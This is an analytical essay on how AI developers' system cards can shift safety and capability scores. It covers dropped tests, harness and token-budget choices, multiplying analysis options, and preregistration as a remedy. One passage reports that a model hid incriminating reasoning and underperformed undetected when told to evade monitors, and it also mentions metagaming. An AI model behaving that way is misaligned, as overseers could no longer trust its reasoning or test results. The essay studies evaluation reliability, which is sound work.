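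For Anti-Scheming, the evidence of a grading fault is weaker. OpenAI says that the monitor made some concrete mistakes and that the estimate of how often it caught problem cases rests on few examples. Those are good reasons to distrust the size of the fall, but they would also have justified keeping the test in the card with a warning. A reader worried about hidden misconduct would probably want to see this test more than most of the others.

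Dropping low-scoring tests also raises an average. Suppose a model averages 80% on 13 tests and scores 50% on two of them. Without those two, its average is about 85%, although the model has not changed. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI describes the new model's monitorability as comparable to that of the other GPT-5 reasoning models, on a suite that no longer includes two of the earlier tests. That may well be true, but the claim covers a smaller suite than the one on which GPT-5.4 Thinking had looked somewhat worse than GPT-5 Thinking.

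GPT-5.5 did worse on two health tests, but OpenAI kept both in the card, which counts against the suspicion that it removes whatever scores badly. OpenAI again inspected the failures by hand. On one test, the monitor had mistaken an answer the model only considered for its final answer. Rewording the monitor's instructions helped only a little, and OpenAI concluded that monitorability had fallen slightly. On the other, the model's reasoning was wary of a patient's self-diagnosis, yet the model chose that diagnosis more often. OpenAI called this a genuine fall in monitorability caused by less faithful reasoning.

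OpenAI kept a section on monitorability in the GPT-5.6 card and added one on metagaming, or reasoning about how a grader or monitor will judge the model's work. By September 2026, it was openly reporting a decline. The overview of the GPT-6 Astra card lists lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol's among the seven most important facts about the launch. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's phrase "substantial decrease". OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could underperform on purpose without detection when testers told it to evade monitors. A company trying to hide poor monitorability would be unlikely to report it so prominently. The decline makes the gap left by the two tests more serious, because a repaired Anti-Scheming test run on every model since GPT-5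 could help show whether the trend began before Astra.

### Reasons for removing tasks or tests

An evaluator can have a sound reason to remove a test and still apply that reason selectively. One useful check is whether the evaluator would have removed the test for the same reason if the score had moved the other way.

| Reason | Evidence that supports it | Cause for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Several models score close to the maximum | The test checks for safe behaviour, where a later fall would matter |
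| Faulty tasks or graders | Reviewers find faults without knowing the score, and check successes and failures alike | The review begins after an unwelcome score |
| Contamination | The model met the tasks or answers in training | The evaluator looks for leaks only where the score is inconvenient |
| Overlap | Both tests give similar results for the same models | The removed test had the lower scores |

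Removing faulty tasks after seeing results can move a model's score on a small test across a threshold. Suppose a model solves 11 of 20 tasks, or 55%, and the indicative threshold is 60%. Removing two failed tasks as broken raises the score to 61%, while removing two solved tasks because they were too easy or their answers had leaked lowers it to 50%. Each removal may be correct, but a team that checks only the failed tasks for faults, or only the solved ones, can choose which way the score moves.

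OpenAI had a sound reason to restrict its hacking contests to professional-level challenges, because the easier levels had become too easy for models. Suppose the three original levels have equal numbers of challenges, an older model solves 90%, 70% and 40% of them, and a newer one solves 98%, 95% and 70%. The average rises from 67% to 88% over all three levels, and from 40% to 70% on professional challenges alone. In this example, the restriction lowers both scores and makes the improvement look larger. It also focuses on the challenges most relevant to severe attacks, and GPT-5.4 Thinking still scored high enough for OpenAI to treat it as High.

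OpenAI's sorting of the challenges leaves some room for selection, because an in-house expert assigned the levels by judgement. The written criteria limit this, since a professional or collegiate challenge must require at least two linked exploitation steps and must not be solvable by copying textbook examples. The selection for MLE-Bench, the data-science test, is looser. OpenAI kept competitions with less than 50 GB of data and a running time below ten hours, which anyone can check, and then chose 30 of the "most interesting and diverse". That last step would allow subset hacking, although nothing in the card suggests it happened. Naming the 30 competitions would remove most of the doubt.

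Saturation is a strong reason to retire a capability test. Once Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had both scored 100% on Cybench, the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI likewise did not run its hacking contests on GPT-5.5 Pro because GPT-5.5 had saturated them.

A safety test can still be useful after models reach a perfect score because it can reveal a later decline. In OpenAI's tests of disallowed content, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking all scored 1.000 on extremism, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.925. If OpenAI had dropped the category after three perfect scores, nobody outside the company would have seen the decline. OpenAI says that most of the declines in the table reporting these scores were not statistically significant, but it does not identify the ones that were.

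OpenAI handled a similar case less openly. The original GPT-5.4 card reported two tests of resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads), one through connectors to other services and one through function calls. The function-call score fell from 1.000 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.996 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.978 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the second drop means that about five times as many attacks succeeded. The GPT-5.5 card omits the function-call test without comment and includes only the connector test. In September, OpenAI said that it had retired both tests because recent models had saturated them.

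OpenAI had a better reason to drop both tests, because they used examples from the same data it had trained the models on. It had warned that the results did not show how models would cope with new attacks. In Astra's tests of fixed jailbreak prompts, half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of training. This change directly addresses contamination, and the reason for making it does not depend on any model's score.

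Private tests can prevent contamination, but they make it harder to check why questions were removed. OpenAI created its test of tacit laboratory knowledge with a partner and never published it, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers. If OpenAI removed ten questions, though, outsiders would have to trust its reason. Removals from the public hacking challenges are easier to check, but models may have been trained on published solutions.

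Overlap can also justify a removal, but it needs figures. OpenAI removed two image tests, on illicit behaviour and attack planning, from the GPT-5.5 card on the grounds that its disallowed-content tests already covered those harms. GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 1.000 on both, so the removal did not hide a weakness, though a model that refuses a written request might still respond to the same request in a picture. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the harassment and hate categories became one, to avoid duplication. Harassment had been the lowest-scoring of the nine categories for all four models in the GPT-5.5 card:

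| Category and card | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, GPT-5.5 card | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Hate, GPT-5.5 card | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Hate, merged, GPT-5.6 card | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 1.000 |

The merged scores for the three oldest models match their earlier scores for hate alone, to three decimal places. If the merged test includes the harassment examples, those models should have scored lower. GPT-5.4 Thinking, for instance, would have scored about 0.87 if hate and harassment were weighted equally. OpenAI most likely copied the old figures instead of rerunning the models. If so, the error makes the older models look better than they should, and OpenAI's newer models look worse by comparison. GPT-5.5's rise is also partly explained, because OpenAI had traced its score of 0.868 to translation requests that did not violate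 its policies. Still, the weakest row is gone, and the table no longer shows how any model does on harassment alone. OpenAI did keep the gore category, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.708 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.800, and it acknowledged the drop.

### Making a replacement checkable

When a developer replaces a test and changes models at the same time, readers cannot separate the two effects. If an older model scored 90% on the old test and its successor scores 60% on the new one, the new test may be harder or the successor may be worse. Running both models on both tests once would settle the question. If the older model scores 90% on the old test and 45% on the new one, while its successor scores 93% and 60%, the new test is harder and separates the models more clearly.

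OpenAI came close to this when it changed HealthBench for GPT-5.5. Longer answers tend to score higher on that benchmark, so OpenAI deducted 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, with a matching bonus for shorter answers. It published the adjusted score, the unadjusted score and the average length for five models. GPT-5.1 had the highest unadjusted score, 64.2, and the lowest adjusted one, 50.9, because its answers averaged 4,222 characters. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 2.7 points before the adjustment and 2.5 after it, which shows that the new rule did not create the improvement. GPT-5.5 scored below GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both before and after the adjustment.

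In the same update, OpenAI switched to a new implementation of HealthBench and rescored the older models, and readers can't separate out the effect of this change. GPT-5.4's unadjusted score fell from 62.6 in its own card to 55.7, while its average answer shrank from 3,311 characters to 2,275. GPT-5.2's score fell only from 63.3 to 60.7, and its answers stayed about the same length. The new software may explain these changes, or OpenAI may have tested a later version of GPT-5.4. One run of the old implementation on the same model version would have shown which.

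For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI replaced a jailbreak benchmark based on StrongReject, an older set of harmful requests, with a test that uses longer conversations in which an attacker adapts to the model's replies. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Thinking on the new test, so readers can compare the three models directly. But it didn't report a StrongReject score for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so readers can't compare that model's results with the StrongReject scores in earlier system cards.

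In September, after publishing its report on Astra, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests. It kept the original results in the main text, added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix and recorded the change in a dated log. Such a log is useful even when a change removes information. In another entry, OpenAI wrote that it had removed a plot comparing metagaming measures "to reduce confusion". Readers therefore know that the plot existed, but a copy in the appendix would have let them judge whether it was confusing.

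A developer can make most removals checkable by stating in a few lines which tasks or how many it removed, why, when it made the decision, and the last scores on the old version for both the new model and its predecessor. If the reason is a fault in the test, the developer should also run the repaired version on the model whose score exposed the fault. For Anti-Scheming, that means running it on GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5 Thinking. If the gap between them closes under the better grader, OpenAI's explanation was right, and if it remains, the decline on the original test was real.

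## Choosing the test settings, and how choices combine

Even when the tasks, the grader and the number of attempts are fixed, an evaluator still has to choose the harness, the token limit, the amount of reasoning, the wording of the prompt and the service that hosts the model. Some of these settings barely affect a score, and others change it by tens of points.

### Harness

In a newsletter post on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, reports that changing only the harness on SWE-bench Verified moved the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the comparison covered three harnesses, so a wider search might have found larger gaps. Epoch AI later upgraded its own harness for this benchmark, in February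 2026, so its older and newer scores are comparable only for models it reran.

The harness can also change which model looks better. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives scores for three sizes of GPT-5.4 on programming tasks, using two harnesses. Terminus-2 gives the model only a command line, while Codex CLI is OpenAI's own coding tool.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | OpenAI's reported score |
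|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

On Terminus-2, the full model leads the smallest, nano, by 13 points. On Codex CLI, the lead shrinks to under 3 points, and nano scores higher than mini. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% on Terminus-2, 6 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on the same harness. In the two developers' published figures, GPT-5.4 is 4 points ahead, because Anthropic had reported only 53.4% for Opus 4.6.

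### One model, two harnesses, one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, whose *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the record of play once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history, instead of deletion. On the public games, these changes raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth.

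These are the settings OpenAI uses in its own products, so the correction is reasonable, although it began with a disappointing score.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran GPT-6 Astra both ways and published the results on the day the model launched. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows every combination it ran, including six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

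| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six scores. This hardly matters on the Provider Adapter, where the worst score is 96.7%, but on the Standard harness scores vary by 45 points across effort levels. Astra did better there with no reasoning than with low effort, but the table has only one score per cell, so readers can't tell whether that was chance.

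OpenAI put the 99.9% in its launch announcement. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many outlets, including TNW, then compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison shows a gain of 92 points. With both scores from the same harness, the gain is 55 points, which is still very large.

TNW also relays *Fortune*'s finding that OpenAI changed five figures in the announcement after publishing it. One was the ExploitBench score of Sol, the older model, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the new figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell for that model. For ARC-AGI-3, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6%, which matches the Provider Adapter at max effort, while the published 99.9% matches it at high effort. OpenAI may simply have switched to the setting with the higher score.

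The 62.7% figure is the one for ranking Astra against its rivals, because OpenAI advises evaluators to compare models on a shared harness or on a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. The 99.9% figure is more relevant to danger, because the adapter relies on documented features that any paying developer, including an attacker, can use. A safety team that had tested a dangerous skill only on the Standard harness could have missed most of that skill.

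### Token budget

Evaluators usually stop an attempt after a set number of tokens. In a UK AISI cyber range that OpenAI cites, raising this limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI doesn't say whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. On a 32-step range, a model that had completed 10 steps would reach about 16 with a relative gain of 59%, or about 29 with a gain of 59 points.

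The Last Ones, a UK AISI cyber range, simulates an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model that UK AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. For three of the models on its chart, UK AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 runs from there to 100 million, so the curve is noisiest where a plateau would appear.

If a model's score is still rising at the largest token budget tested, that score is a lower bound on the model's best score, which is higher by an unknown amount. Let *T* be the number of tokens the model needs to solve a task on a given attempt, with *T* infinite if it never would. The score at budget *B* is the share of attempts for which *T* ≤ *B*. Raising *B* can add successes but not remove any, so the score never falls as the budget grows.

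This argument assumes that the attempt ends at the first success. A model that keeps working without confirmation that it has succeeded may replace a right answer with a wrong one. A limit on turns or time can also flatten the curve, so a flat curve does not prove that there is a ceiling.

The evaluator also chooses where the curve ends. AISI says in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold. It also found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. If both hold, the model would score 17.5% at 10 million tokens. With an indicative threshold of 20%, an accurate chart that stops at 10 million tokens would show the model below the threshold, and an equally accurate one that stops at 50 million would show it crossing at about 14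 million.

Cost is often a weak reason to stop this kind of test early, though it is the usual one. UK AISI paid about $10 for an average run at the 50-million-token limit and less than $60 for the most expensive. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks could be solved only with a budget between 10 million and 50 million tokens.

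The token budget also changes estimates of progress. For its narrow hacking tasks, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the 80% time horizon of the best models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling times hardly depended on how one averages the human times, but that finding does not cover the choice of budget. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a fixed small budget underestimates their ability more than that of older models.

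The effect of a larger token budget depends on the benchmark. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task and budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets in mathematics, command-line tasks and expert knowledge, but on HealthBench every model levelled off within its usual budget.

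McFadyen and colleagues ran each test twice. In one version, the harness told the model whether each answer was correct and let it submit up to 999 answers. Like pass@k, this setup would overstate how well a model does on questions whose answers the user cannot check.

Comparing different runs at different budgets mixes the effect of the budget with luck. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) avoids this by replaying finished attempts under lower spending caps, so the model, tasks and attempts stay the same. Success rose with the budget on Cybench, but additional spending brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a defensive security benchmark. A developer could therefore justify a small budget for some tests if it had first tried a large one.

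### Prompt, temperature and provider

Minor settings can have smaller effects, or no measurable effect. Epoch AI looked at four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each library has its own prompt, and their default temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses words, range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

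The Decoder repeats that range but omits Epoch AI's caveat that the differences were not statistically significant. A score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of 3 points, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it reran a single setup, so this test doesn't show that the prompt matters. But an evaluator who tries every setting and keeps the 80% still gets a score inflated by chance, an effect known as the winner's curse.

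The company that hosts the model can make a much larger difference. Open models can be run by many providers, and Epoch AI tested several of these models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs each. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some providers and under 40% through others, by The Decoder's reading of the chart. Some providers refused requests when traffic was heavy, cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong, which is harsher than its normal practice, so part of the gap reflects its grading rule. Outside evaluators often cannot avoid these faults, though developers testing their own models can.

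There is also evidence that published scores are sometimes accurate. Epoch AI compared GPQA-Diamond scores for the best models of eight developers with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of them. The seven scores that developers reported themselves averaged about 1 point higher than Epoch AI's. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the comparison could reliably detect only large exaggerations. Unlike a test of cyber intrusion, GPQA-Diamond involves no tools, long attempts or token budget that could run out partway through, so it has few settings to vary.

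### Settings in tests of behaviour

Tests of model behavior show the same sensitivity. In a preregistered study, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three harnesses, giving 60,112 scored answers in total.

Two harnesses changed the average safety score by less than 2 points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts for several copies of the model and then combines their answers, but the splitting step dropped the multiple-choice options, which in effect changed the question. It also lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy test by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, opposite changes that the average doesn't show.

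In a separate experiment, Gringras gave models the same questions with and without answer options, which changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. Some of that difference may come from the grading, because a model graded the open answers and a program graded the multiple-choice ones. The choice of grader did matter elsewhere, since a simple keyword rule for spotting refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Gringras did not test whether results are equally fragile for deception or sabotage, which are more serious than the problems these benchmarks measure.

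### How the choices multiply

An evaluator who considers three harnesses, three budgets, three effort levels, two rules for grading cheating and three values of *k* has

3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 162

possible figures for one model on one set of tasks. Two versions of the prompt would make it 324. Gringras's registered plan lists 29 open choices. If each had only two options, there would be more than 500 million combinations.

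Producing all 162 figures takes only 27 evaluation runs, because the grading rules and the values of *k* use the same saved attempts. If the evaluator runs each attempt at the largest budget and replays it at the smaller ones, nine runs are enough. The price of those runs varies widely. ARC Prize's table of twelve scores for Astra cost about $358,000 in total, which would discourage a casual search, while UK AISI's hacking tests are cheap enough to repeat many times.

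The count doesn't show how far apart the figures are. On the Provider Adapter, for example, Astra's scores were nearly identical across six effort levels. The 162 figures also aren't independent, because many of them come from the same attempts, so luck raises the highest figure less than it would if they were.

### One experiment in 2,430 versions

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran one experiment in 2,430 defensible ways. The experiment tested whether language models show anchoring, people's tendency to let a number they have just seen pull their estimates towards it. The 2,430 specifications (9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2) combined nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers.

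For each one, Vaccaro calculated an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when it pulls the estimate towards itself. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from clearly negative, meaning the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1.0. One researcher could pick three models from different families and truthfully report consistent, human-like anchoring, while another could pick different models and truthfully report none.

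Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and makes no claim about whether models anchor. Some of the spread probably reflects real differences between the nine models and between the five questions. An index for a single question also varies more than an average over a whole benchmark. A developer writing a system card has one model to report on and would normally average over the questions, which leaves 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 of the 2,430 combinations.

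Risk tests also tend to limit testers' choices more than a new experiment does. Vaccaro notes that fixed test sets and standard metrics restrict the choices in ordinary benchmarking, and OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds in advance. The width of Vaccaro's range therefore doesn't show how far a hacking score could move. But a fixed threshold still leaves the harness, the budget and *k* open, and OpenAI's tests have lost tasks and changed rules between releases. Tests of deception and sabotage are closer to Vaccaro's case, since the testers often write the scenarios and prompts themselves and no outside standard sets an acceptable rate.

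### One figure and a threshold

ARC-AGI-3 has no danger threshold, but if one were set at 50%, nine of Astra's twelve scores in ARC Prize's table would be above it. The other three all come from the Standard harness at medium effort or less.

In a hacking test with all 162 combinations, a hypothetical model has a 3% chance of solving any task on one attempt under the weakest settings and the strict grading rule. Each step up in harness, budget or effort multiplies that chance by 1.5, and so does using the lenient rule. The indicative threshold is 50%.

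| Metric | Combinations | Lowest score | Highest score | Combinations above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 54 | 3% | 51% | 1 |
| pass@4 | 54 | 11% | 94% | 14 |
| pass@12 | 54 | 31% | over 99.9% | 49 |

Of the combinations, 64 are above the line and 98 are below it. The choice of *k* almost determines the result at pass@1 and pass@12, but at pass@4 the result depends on the other settings. A developer could defend any row, and within that row could defend a small budget because outsiders have used it before, or a large one because attackers are patient.

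Suppose the developer publishes a pass@12 of 42%. This model gets that score when every setting but one is at its weakest, and 64 other combinations would put it over the threshold. A much weaker model, with a 0.26% chance of success per attempt under the weakest settings, can also get a pass@12 of 42%, but only with the strongest harness, the largest budget, the highest effort and the lenient rule. None of the 162 combinations would put it over the threshold. Only the first model needs a closer look, but the published figure is the same for both.

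Naming the settings beside the figure helps, because readers can see that the weaker model was already tested with the strongest settings on the list and the other model was not. Readers still wouldn't know whether stronger settings would raise the second model's score by 2 points or by 50.

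## Analysis plans fixed before the results

If an evaluator writes down the settings, the grading rules and the value of *k* before the first attempt, the score can't influence those choices. Scientists call such a record a preregistration when they file it with a public registry, which dates it and keeps the original version. Medical researchers have registered trials for about 25 years. Psychologists took up the practice later, after a replication project found significant effects in only 36% of the repeated studies, compared with 97% of the originals.

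A preregistration fixes the analysis choices, which Gelman and Loken write as φ, before the data *y* exist. It can still contain branches, such as rerunning any attempt whose server log shows a fault, or switching to harder tasks if the model solves more than 90% of the first set. These branches make the analysis depend on the data, but the evaluator has written out the whole function φ(*y*), so anyone can work out how often it would produce a false alarm.

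A plan can close off each choice that affects a score. If it specifies *n* and *k*, the team can't compute every value from pass@1 to pass@16 and pick one. If it specifies the checkpoint, the team can't swap in a luckier or weaker one. A list of tasks makes any missing task visible, and specifying one harness, one budget and one effort level leaves far fewer figures to choose from. METR's rule of counting cheating as failure works like a plan for a single choice, because METR adopted it before testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

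Preregistration doesn't stop a team from committing to a weak test harness, or from filing a plan and never publishing the result. Registered reports, a format that some journals offer, address both problems. The journal sends the plan to reviewers before the researchers collect data, so reviewers can object to a weak test while there is still time to change it. The journal then accepts the article in principle and publishes it whatever the results show. System cards aren't published in journals, but a developer could get much of the same protection by having an outside evaluator approve the test plan and by promising to publish every planned result.

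### Results with and without a plan

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All the later trials had registered with the public database ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, which meant declaring a main outcome, and none of the earlier ones had.

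Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their investigators had not declared a main outcome in advance, they could have presented that measure as the finding, and the success rate after 2000 might have been similar to the rate before.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes around 2000 could explain part of the fall. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a change in placebo use, since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. They also mention the argument that fewer effective drugs were reaching trials. In addition, 18 of the 25 later trials started before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so their investigators can't have registered at the outset, although they may still have registered before seeing the results.

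In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of the gap may arise because researchers use registered reports to test hypotheses they doubt.

The evidence is weaker for preregistration without a journal's prior commitment to publish. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and their researchers more often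 calculated the required sample size in advance.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Van den Akker and colleagues counted many results per paper, including minor ones, while Scheel and colleagues counted only the first hypothesis. Registered reports also remove journals' preference for positive findings, which preregistering alone does not. But the matched comparison comes closest to testing a plan on its own, and it found no sign that the plan reduced selective analysis. A developer that files plans without outside review or a promise to publish should expect less benefit than the heart trials suggest.

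### Vague plans and undisclosed departures

A plan restrains its author only if somebody compares it with the published result. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the trial's protocol or, failing that, its registry entry. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change.

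| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials with at least one discrepancy | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Planned main outcomes correctly reported | 76% of 97 |
| Planned secondary outcomes correctly reported | 55% of 818 |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 365 |
| Correction letters that the journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare such changes, yet two of them, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, rejected every letter. Checking one trial took between one and seven hours. An outsider could probably compare a system card with an analysis plan in a similar time, but only if the developer has filed a plan.

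Six weeks of articles in five journals is a narrow sample. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 articles covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical, and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a main outcome. Many of those articles didn't record whether researchers had disclosed the change, so the share of studies with undisclosed changes must be lower.

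Clinical trials that change their main outcome tend to report larger treatment effects. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that 130 of 389 trials had changed a main outcome between registration and publication, and that these trials reported effects 16% larger on average than trials that had not. Many other trials never had a usable plan. Of the 559 trials checked, 92 were registered only after the study ended, and 74 were registered without a clear main outcome.

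Psychologists' early plans had the same weaknesses. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined 38 plans behind articles with a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They excluded 11, four because they could not tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basic details such as the statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed the plan completely, one disclosed every departure and 24 had at least one departure that the authors did not fully disclose. Undisclosed departures were most common in the analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies). In a later and smaller sample, *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four papers, 28% of those checked, had no undisclosed departures.

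Some departures from a plan are trivial. One team planned to recruit 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and said so. Another excluded four participants under a rule that was not in its plan, then reported that including them did not change the results. The second team's approach is a good model for an evaluator who discovers a broken task halfway through a test.

Vagueness is more harmful in a risk report, because a vague plan looks like a commitment but leaves the choices open. "We will report the model's success rate on professional hacking challenges" allows any *k*, any budget and any treatment of cheating. A plan is specific enough if an outsider with the saved attempts could compute the headline figure without asking the team anything.

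### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro, who ran 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment, also proposed a preregistration form for experiments with AI agents. The form suits tests of deception and sabotage particularly well, but most of it also applies to tests of ability.

In the first part of the plan, which covers the setup, researchers give the exact version of the model. If they use it through a company's interface, they add the date of access, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. They fix the temperature, the random seeds, the token and time limits and the number of retries. They include every prompt word for word, because small changes in phrasing or layout can change the answers.

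The second part covers grading. Researchers name the main outcome and the rule for interpreting it. If a model grades the answers, they record the grader's version and prompt, and how they will settle disagreements between graders. They decide in advance whether to exclude, retry or count malformed answers and refusals.

Vaccaro also asks for the history of pilot tests: how many prompts the researchers tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one is normal, but if the researchers kept the prompt that gave the expected pattern, the registered test is more likely to show that pattern again. In a risk report, the history also helps readers interpret a low score, which is stronger evidence if the team tried fifteen prompts to raise it than if it tried one.

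Researchers label each analysis as confirmatory if it tests a hypothesis stated in advance, or exploratory if it is used to look for new ones. If they plan to check a result on several models or prompts, they list them all in advance and report the result for each. Registering three models and reporting all three gives much stronger evidence than testing six and reporting only the three that worked.

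Some economists have argued that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to try many versions without reporting them. The objection is strongest where outsiders can cheaply repeat the experiment themselves. They usually can't repeat a system card's tests, which may use private tasks and versions of the model that the developer never releases. Publishing the code lets others reproduce the final analysis but doesn't show them the ones the team abandoned.

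The harder objection is that a researcher can run the whole experiment, find the version that works and then register it. Vaccaro's form includes a declaration that data collection has not begun, but nobody can verify it. The only deterrent to a false declaration is the risk to the researcher's reputation.

### Registering before the model exists

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a commitment that doesn't depend on honesty. Preregistration protects an ordinary study because the data don't exist when the researcher files the plan. An existing language model, by contrast, will answer any question at once. So the researcher should commit to a model that nobody can query yet, in four steps:

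1. Develop the procedure on current models.
2. File the plan, with rules that define which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the procedure on that model unchanged and report the result.

The eligibility rules have to be precise enough for a stranger to apply. They can specify model families, a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score and the share of unusable answers at which the researcher moves on to the next model.

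Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-written. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the team took the true figure to be zero and counted a result of 3% or more as a false effect. In the second, models judged which day in each of 100 pairs of daily food logs had fewer calories. The later day had fewer about half the time, so the team counted a result of 53% or more for the later day as a false effect. They tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

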